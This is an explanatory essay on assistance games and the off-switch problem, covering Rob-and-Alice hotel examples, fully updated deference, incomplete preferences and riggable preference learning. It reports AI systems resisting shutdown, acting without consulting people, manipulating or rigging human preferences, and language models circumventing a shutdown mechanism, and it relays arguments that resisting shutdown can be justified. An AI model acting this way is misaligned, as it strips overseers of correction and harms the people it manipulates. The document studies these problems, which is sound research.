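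A robot may also be able to detect that its model is too simple. In the method that Milli and colleagues propose, the robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it works out which objective would make that order most likely, and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that order alone. If its model is adequate, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulation, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features without making the others worse. However, the trial can reveal only gaps that affect the orders given during it, so a car that spends its trial on dry roads won't detect that its model leaves out ice.

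### Misheard answers

Even if Alice never makes a mistake, Rob may misread her answer. Neth works out how often this has to happen before Rob should stop asking. Suppose again that Alice's utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Let ε be the probability that Rob hears a yes as a no, or a no as a yes. If he asks, there are two ways in which he might end up booking:

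- Alice likes the hotel and he hears her correctly. This has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − ε) and is worth 45 on average.
- Alice dislikes the hotel and he mishears her. This has a probability of 0.1 × ε and is worth −5 on average.

Asking is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, this is less than 40, so Rob does better by booking without asking. The same calculation for the other two hotel cases shows how strongly the result depends on his confidence.

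| Range of Alice's utility | Gain from asking if Rob never mishears | Error rate above which he should book at once |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

A better microphone would prevent some of these errors. But Alice may also say something she doesn't mean, because she is being polite, deceiving herself or bargaining. Designers could tell Rob to ignore that possibility, but an assistant that never expects people to mislead it would be bad at many other tasks.

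This result is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, because the theorem lets Rob hear the answer and then decide for himself, whereas deferring commits him to doing whatever he hears. Suppose ε is 2% and he hears a no. There is still about a 16% chance that Alice likes the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is worth about 2.8. Rob is therefore willing to listen to her, but he books the hotel whatever he hears.

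One could reply that Rob is right to do this. If his probabilities are reasonable, a no from Alice is quite likely to be a mistake, and overruling it helps her on average. Neth accepts that Rob may be acting rationally, but points out that whether he defers to Alice depends on his starting probabilities. The off-switch game was supposed to make a machine safe even if its designers couldn't specify exactly what people want. Its designers would instead have to get the starting probabilities right, which is presumably just as hard.

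The problem is also less serious for drastic actions than the hotel example suggests, as long as the machine recognises the danger. Suppose that a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 50 and a 1% chance of being worth −2,000. Acting at once has an expected value of 29.5, and the machine should ask first unless it mishears people more than about 29% of the time. But if it put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, it should act without asking once its error rate exceeded about 0.04%. Neth imagines a machine that is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. People would badly want this machine to ask first, but its confidence makes it less likely to do so.

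Benavoli and colleagues answer part of this objection by proving that, in their game, a person has no reason to lie to a machine whose only goal is to maximise her utility. The proof doesn't help if she deceives herself or the machine receives her message incorrectly, and they acknowledge that people may have reasons to lie when a machine serves several of them.

### Machines that avoid evidence

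Good's theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that either will be true of real machines.

Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so a machine that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. A machine that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also have reason to avoid evidence. Designers could choose not to build such machines. But many people are themselves cautious about risk and ambiguity, and Neth thinks they may want machines that share this caution.

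More ordinary machines also have trouble with Bayes' rule. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, so a real machine can only approximate it, and a sophisticated one should expect its updating to go wrong sometimes. For example, Rob might think there is a 2% chance of a fault that makes him treat a yes as a no and a no as a yes. This affects his decision in the same way as a 2% chance of mishearing Alice, so in the second hotel case he would book without asking.

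Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating is still much better than ignoring uncertainty. They concede that nobody has settled how a machine should keep updating in a changing world, or whether it will choose to update at all. Neth's argument mainly shows that a machine isn't guaranteed to ask, since one that updates slightly badly will still ask whenever it expects to gain a lot by asking. But Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if a machine can make irreversible changes, and he sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare.

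### Knowing things that the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study the case where the machine also has private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is for old or new systems. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the value of running it.

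| | Code for old systems | Code for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | 3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with an old system doesn't know which code she has been offered, and running it would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. A user with a new system would get 2 on average, so she agrees. The average over all users is 1.

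The assistant can do better by running code for old systems without asking and asking only about code for new ones. Running the old code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the user knows the code is for new systems, so she refuses if her system is old and gets 5 if it is new. The overall average is then 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without consulting a perfectly rational user, even though it shares her goals.

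An obvious remedy is for the assistant to say which code it has written. The user could then make the right choice every time, which would raise the average payoff to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among its best policies. But telling her only part of it can make the assistant defer less. Giving the human more information of her own can also have this effect. Another version of the example has three operating systems, numbered 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user knows only the first digit of her version, the assistant does best by always asking. If she knows the full number, it does best by running one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

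Garber and colleagues argue that a policy can give users better results in a model and still be open to objection, because the model's payoffs may leave out some of what people want. A machine that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs could then do harm. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how often situations like their examples arise in practice. However, one of their general results is that any assistant that knows everything the human knows has a best policy under which it never asks her.

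### A wrong model of the person

A machine can also fail to defer because it explains away what people tell it. Suppose that Rob is 99% sure that Alice secretly wants the expensive hotel, and thinks that she often refuses treats out of guilt. By his reckoning, she would refuse 60% of the time if she wanted the hotel and 90% of the time if she didn't. After one refusal, the probability that she wants it is

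(0.99 × 0.6) / (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9),

or 98.5%. If he treated every refusal as separate evidence, she would have to refuse twelve times before he thought it more likely that she didn't want it. If he believed that guilt would make her refuse equally often in both cases, no number of refusals would change his mind. Rob is still uncertain and still updates by Bayes' rule, but his model of Alice prevents him from learning from her.

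Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* focuses on this kind of error. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. The off-switch theorem assumes that the human and the machine have exactly the same payoff. A mistake by the designers in the reward function or the starting probabilities would give them a reason to shut the machine down, but it would also mean that the machine is no longer trying to maximise the human's payoff. An instruction to shut down may then give it no information that seems relevant to its goal, so it would have no reason to comply.

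### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a machine's uncertainty won't keep it under control even if it learns well. The machine defers to people only because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can about what they want, it has no reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

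Suppose people want one of three things, and a machine assigns each a probability of one third. Achieving the right one is worth 100, and achieving either of the others is worth nothing. If people switched the machine off, they would achieve a value of 40 on their own. Acting on a guess is worth about 33 on average, so being switched off is better than guessing. But the machine could refuse to be switched off, study people until it learned which thing they wanted, and then achieve it. That is worth almost 100, so the prospect of learning gives the machine a reason to resist now.

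If people want one of those three things, this may turn out well for them. The danger is that they want something the designers left off the machine's list. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is certain people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people tell it that it has misunderstood them and try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, and once it has the answer, it no longer needs them.

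In an exchange with Yudkowsky published in the same article, Russell replied that the example assumes a machine that is completely certain of something false. This could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which they should never do. He added that a small error might not matter much. If the closest objective on the machine's list gave people 99.9% of what the true one would, they would probably still be much better off than by relying on their own efforts.

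Russell also denied that studying people gets around the off-switch theorem. "Do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, and people might object to it, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain that they wouldn't object, it should propose to keep observing and let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the machine continuing to do it.

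Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning before it becomes certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth looking for. It then acts on the average of the objectives that remain, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. And if the designers had left out a line of code, the finished machine would not let them add it.

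Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% would resolve this disagreement if designers could be sure of it, but an objective can look nearly right and still lead to a very bad result, as it did when the town's software counted only roads and parks. If the uncertain version of that software included every combination of roads, parks and clinics but left out schools, no vote or protest could lead it to fund schools.

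Making the machine permanently uncertain would not solve this, because uncertainty gives it a reason to listen only while it expects to learn something.

### Does uncertainty only restate the problem?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers the emphasis on uncertainty a distraction. Under Russell's proposal, designers need a learning rule that leads to a good objective instead of needing the objective itself. Ngo thinks this restates the original problem without making it easier.

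Russell answers this kind of criticism, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, by arguing that a method can be much easier to specify than its result. Few people could guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a short procedure that finds it and prove that the procedure is correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. He doesn't think that anyone knows such a rule, or that having one would make a machine accept correction if the rule turned out to be wrong. The comparison with square roots also makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because a programmer can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, while nobody has a similar test for whether a machine has correctly learned what people want.

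Rohin Shah criticised *Human Compatible* for neglecting inner alignment, but he is more sympathetic to assistance games. He doesn't think it is a flaw that an assistive machine might refuse to be switched off, just as caring parents wouldn't grant a toddler's wish, made during a tantrum, that they were dead. He also isn't worried that such a machine would eventually pursue a fixed objective. He argues that people distrust fixed objectives because they expect to choose the wrong one, whereas this machine would have strong reasons to get it right first. With billions of years ahead of it, the machine could reasonably spend a thousand years learning one more fact about human preferences if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards.

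However, all of this assumes that the designers have correctly specified what people might want and how their behaviour reflects it, and Shah says that nobody knows how to do this. He also worries that a small error could have terrible results, though he notes that there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. He doesn't work on the approach mainly because developers now get their most capable systems from deep learning. They select a program that performs well in training but don't design how it reasons, so they can't simply give it uncertainty about human preferences. AssistanceZero later showed, though only in Minecraft, that an assistant can combine neural networks with explicit uncertainty about a person's goal.

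Other defenders of the approach say that critics confuse two problems. Suppose the machine gives the true objective some probability at the start, and later resists being switched off because it believes a shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, people should be glad that it resisted. If it is wrong, a more capable machine should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference is dangerous only if the starting probabilities are wrong or developers don't take enough care to keep the machine's beliefs accurate.

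This usefully separates the two problems but leaves the harder one unsolved. A more intelligent machine can correct its mistakes about facts, but it still relies on the rule its designers gave it to decide what counts as evidence about human preferences. If that rule makes Rob treat Alice's refusals as a result of guilt, a cleverer Rob will only become better at explaining them away. If the designers were confident they had the right rule, they would have much less need for an off switch.

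### People without a single utility function

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) challenges the assumption, shared by others in this dispute, that there is a true objective for the machine to find. It argues that the function a machine in an assistance game is meant to learn may not exist. The machine can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that she has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that AI should aim to maximise people's preferences at all.

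His argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, some outcomes are neither better than, worse than nor equal to others, so no ranking can include them all. For example, a moderator of online discussions has to balance free expression against users' safety, and there may be no correct way to weigh the two for a machine to discover.

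Berlin's view is influential but disputed. Even if it is true, it may not matter for many of the decisions an off switch is meant for, because a person who can't rank liberty against equality can still firmly prefer that a machine not destroy her town.

Benavoli and colleagues try to adapt assistance games to people with incomplete preferences by giving each person several utility functions instead of one. Suppose Alice judges hotels by comfort and location. A quiet hotel outside the city scores 8 for comfort and 3 for location, and a noisy one in the centre scores 4 and 7. Neither is better on both counts, so she can't say which she prefers. If Rob forces her to choose, she has to weigh comfort against location. She picks the quiet hotel if she gives comfort more than half the weight and the noisy one if she gives it less. If that weight varies with her mood, her answers will vary too.

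Alice now looks to Rob like someone who keeps making mistakes, although she has been perfectly rational. The earlier result showed that a machine certain of its estimate never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues regard this as a flaw in how developers collect human ratings for chatbots, because raters usually have to choose between two answers even if they find them incomparable.

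Their remedy is to let Alice say that she can't choose, so that Rob can learn both of her utility functions. They prove that if she is rational, no other action is then better for Rob than deferring to her. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it doesn't show that deferring is better than the alternatives. Rob also can't use the theory to choose between two incomparable actions. Spizzirri objects that a machine must eventually do something. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and he thinks the last is impractical when there are many decisions.

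Benavoli and colleagues don't rely on uncertainty alone for the off switch. They consider giving the machine a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. If the bonus is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a machine with eleven tasks left gains more by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed. To prevent any number of tasks from outweighing the instruction, they propose a strict order of priority, in which the machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties.

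They leave open how to build this into a real system. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which leading language models sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models circumvented the mechanism more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the instructions that should take precedence over others.

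## Whether an uncertain machine still has reason to influence preferences

The original worry about feeds was that they would change what people want. The standard assistance game, which Lazarski and Fisac also use, rules this out by fixing the human's objective at the start. But a real assistant would talk to the person, choose what she sees and suggest things to try, and any of these could change her preferences while the assistant was learning them.

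### Talking up the hotel

In the version of the hotel example where Alice's utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, asking her is worth 18. If Rob can talk up the hotel before he asks, and this raises her valuation by 20 whatever it was, her valuation will lie between −20 and 80. She then approves 80% of the time, and when she does, she values the booking at 40 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, judged by her later preferences.

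By her original preferences, the talk has only made her less selective. She now says yes whenever her original utility was above −20, which is still 80% of the time. The original utilities in those cases average only 20, so asking is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16.

| Preferences used to judge | Ask plainly | Talk up the hotel, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Later | 18 | 32 |
| Original | 18 | 16 |

Rob talks up the hotel if he serves Alice's later preferences, but not if he serves her original ones. In both cases he is equally uncertain and leaves the decision to her. A compromise between the two standards doesn't help much. If her later preferences get a weight of w and her original ones get the rest, talking up the hotel is worth 16 + 16w, which exceeds the 18 from not doing so once w is more than one-eighth.

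A more persuasive Rob could raise her valuation by 40. She would then approve every time, and asking would be worth 50 by her later preferences but 10 by her original ones, which is what booking without asking is worth by those original preferences. Rob would still defer to her and she could still stop him, but he could no longer learn anything from her answer about what she originally wanted.

Neth briefly raises the possibility that an uncertain machine still has reason to influence preferences. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change anyone's utility function. But Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and Rob may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Neth points out that a machine that lets people switch it off could still have this incentive.

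### Games in which preferences can change

Some models do let preferences change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for changing preferences only when the sequence is fixed in advance, and they show that learning can fail without this restriction. In one of their games, the human has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the assistant scores a point by naming what she currently wants. The best fixed strategies would score in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who picks each new preference after seeing the play so far can hold the human and the assistant to half, however long they practise.

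That opponent wants the players to fail, whereas an assistant that shared the human's reward would steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. The paper's measure of success would not detect this, because it compares the players with the best fixed strategies for the preferences that actually arose. An assistant that had simplified the human's preferences could therefore get an excellent score.

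*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) takes the opposite approach and treats influence as a skill robots should have. In its simulations, robots help people whose goals, or preferred ways of reaching for a cup, can change. A robot that treated people as unchanging made too little effort to influence them. Dropping this false assumption therefore gives a machine a more accurate model of people, but also a reason to use that model to influence them.

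### Russell on changeable preferences

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, allows for preferences to change. He wants machines to learn and serve the current preferences of people now alive, because later generations may find today's attitudes as repulsive as people now find Roman gladiator fights. This avoids locking in old values. But a machine that serves whatever people want at the moment is close to one that maximises real-time reward, and by that standard talking up the hotel can be the better choice. Russell recognises this danger, but he thinks a complete ban on machines changing preferences is impossible, since any useful household robot is likely to affect what people want.

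He separates preference change from preference update, in which a person learns more about preferences she already had. If Alice would love the hotel's garden but doesn't know it has one, telling her about it is closer to an update. The hotel was worth 20 more to her all along, and 32 is the right figure by either standard. If Rob plays on her wish to seem rich, he may be changing her preferences. She would express the same approval in both cases, and a single sales pitch can both update her preferences and change them.

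Russell sees no obvious rational basis for choosing to change one's own preferences. If Alice prefers a cheap hotel and knows that some experience would make her choose an expensive one, she has no reason to seek out that experience. He thinks people who say they would like to want less cake already prefer a future with less cake and want help acting on that preference.

Russell tentatively proposes that machines learn which processes of preference change people accept. He is most comfortable with processes he calls preference-neutral, such as wide travel or introspection, where a person expects to end up with better preferences but can't predict which way they will move. Rob's sales talk isn't neutral in this sense, because it always pushes Alice's valuation up. Neutrality isn't enough for Russell, who notes that few people expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the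 head. He is also wary of nudges, because each one depends on a particular view of a better life, and he urges extreme caution about using machines to make people more altruistic.

This solution has the same problem at a higher level, because a machine may also be able to change which processes people accept. If Alice welcomes persuasion only from those she trusts, Rob could start by winning her trust.

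### When a machine can steer what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse machines that learn their reward function while they are already maximising it. Human feedback then becomes something the machine can try to control. They compare such a machine to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring her a reward of 10 if that is the answer, and medicine a reward of 1. Her way of learning can have different properties, depending on what her parents would say:

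- It is riggable if her mother would say "banker", her father would say "doctor" and she knows this. She can choose her own objective by choosing whom to ask, so she asks her mother.
- It is unriggable but still influenceable if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. She can't make "banker" more likely by choosing one parent. But if the two would in fact disagree, her choice still determines the result.
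- It is uninfluenceable if her parents always agree and she doesn't know on what. Asking either of them only reveals something that was already settled.

Formally, a process is unriggable if the reward function that the machine expects to learn, averaged over all outcomes, is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is the history of what the machine has done and observed, and μ is one of the ways the world might be. In other words, facts about the world determine the right reward function R, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. The standard assistance game has this form because the human's objective is one of the facts. Rob's learning is riggable if he counts only Alice's later preferences.

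A riggable process can make a machine act against every objective it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career turns out to be right. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet the penalty lowers the banker reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0, so asking her mother is worse under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind, while every riggable process does under some relabelling of its reward functions.

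A machine can still have reason to influence an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The machine makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The example also counts against relying on preference-neutral processes, since a machine can exploit a process with no expected direction.

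*Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, a blog post, suggests another way to recognise manipulation. Without manipulation, the values people end up with shouldn't depend sensitively on the values the machine started with. Rescaling the rewards tests this. If the reward for medicine were 100 instead of 1, the child who could rig her career would ask her father instead of her mother, but a child whose parents always agreed would end up in the same career.

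### A child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated grid. An agent can move north to collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one square west and its mother two squares east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer a parent gives about which career to pursue, and until then it values the two careers equally. The counterfactual agent always treats what the mother would say as correct. The table gives each agent's best policy and its reward if the mother is right.

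| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father because he is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
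| The same answer, but unknown which | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer changes its objective. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason. Until it asks, it counts half the value of the money and scores itself at 4.9, but an honest answer would leave it with a doctor's reward. The machine in the off-switch game had reason to consult people because their answers helped it reach a goal it couldn't alter. When answers can alter the goal, a machine may have reason to seek convenient answers and avoid inconvenient ones.

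### Using the answer people would have given

The second agent in the grid uses a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If people tell a machine to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in the envelope an hour from now, the machine can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the machine on, it gains nothing by writing its own note.

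More generally, designers choose a default policy π₀, and the machine's objective is whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

Rob's default could be to ask Alice a plain question. He would then judge every plan by the preferences she would have had after that question. Talking up the hotel would be worth 16 and asking plainly 18, so he would ask plainly.

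However, once Rob has talked up the hotel, nobody can observe how Alice would have answered the plain question, so this method has the same difficulty as other objectives that rely on a baseline. The choice of default can also determine the objective. In the grid, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers had made walking to her the default. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted instead.

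A more serious drawback is that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that designers would have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But Russell proposed uncertain machines because designers can't get everything right in advance. Preventing anyone from modifying the process protects people from a machine that would rig it, but also stops them from correcting mistakes in it.

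An uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee that the machine will leave people as they are, either. Initial reward also uses preferences that the machine can't alter, but Derek's assistant still turned him into an unhappy poet under it.

### Knowledge of people's weaknesses

Rob can learn from Alice's mistakes only if he has some idea of how she makes them. If she refuses treats out of guilt, for example, he has to know this to interpret her answers correctly, but the same knowledge would help him manipulate her.

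*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of what they value. A system that knows only a person's preferences has to offer her something she wants to achieve its goal, while one that knows only her irrationalities can exploit them and give her nothing in return.

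They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day and gets a reward if the user watches it to the end. The probability of this is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliff-hangers, and the tricks she is susceptible to. Watching the video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with 0 for doing something else. Suppose one video matches her tastes perfectly but uses few of the right tricks, with Δ_p² = 0.5. She would watch it to the end 61% of the time, and it would be worth 10 to her. Another video is further from her tastes, with Δ_R² = 0.2, but its tricks suit her well, with Δ_p² = 0.05. She would finish it 78% of the time, at a cost to her of 10, and this is the video that the recommender picks.

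In the simulation, a recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 on average. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3. A recommender that started out knowing only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but its choices got worse for them as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Withholding knowledge of people's weaknesses from a system may therefore protect them only for a while.

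The harm in this model comes from the recommender's objective as much as from its knowledge. A machine rewarded for the user's own benefit would have no reason to exploit her weaknesses, and could use what it knew to help her avoid clickbait. Gorman and Armstrong are more worried about the period before designers have got the objective right, when a machine that already understands people well could resist further corrections. They would prefer the machine to learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then inferring their values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow under Russell's third principle, which makes behaviour the main source of evidence. The simulated users' tastes never change, so the model shows a recommender exploiting people's weaknesses but not changing what they want.

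### Asking permission to persuade

Rob would have an incentive to influence Alice even if he were certain of her utility. Suppose he knows for certain that she values the hotel at −10. He should forget about it if he goes by her original preferences, but talk it up and book it, for a gain of 10, if he goes by her later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also gives examples that full knowledge of people's preferences doesn't settle.

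But uncertainty can help if Rob is also unsure whether Alice minds being persuaded. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she is happy for him to go by her later preferences, and a 50% chance that she wants him to stick to her original ones. Asking plainly about the hotel is worth 18. Talking it up without permission is worth 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 16 = 24. If he first asks whether she minds, he can talk it up only if she doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 18 = 25. So he has a reason to get her permission, just as he had a reason to let her decide about the booking. But the reason is weak, because if he were 99% sure that she wouldn't mind, asking permission would gain him only 0.02, and even a slight inconvenience would outweigh that.

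This works only if the designers have decided that the answer Alice gives before any persuasion is the one that counts. If her later answer counted equally, Rob could persuade her to welcome persuasion. Uncertainty can give Rob a reason to find out what Alice thinks, but he can't use it to determine which of her answers should count.

Even asking Alice for permission may influence her. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research finding that how people are asked affects what they say they prefer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Rob may not even need to say anything persuasive. According to Franklin and colleagues, people often come to like something after doing it, so a single stay in an expensive hotel could change what Alice wants from the next one. They call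 it "futile" to align AI with human preferences without acknowledging that AI can change them. An assistance game that took this into account would have to treat Rob's questions and bookings as possible causes of Alice's preferences, as well as ways to learn about them or satisfy them.
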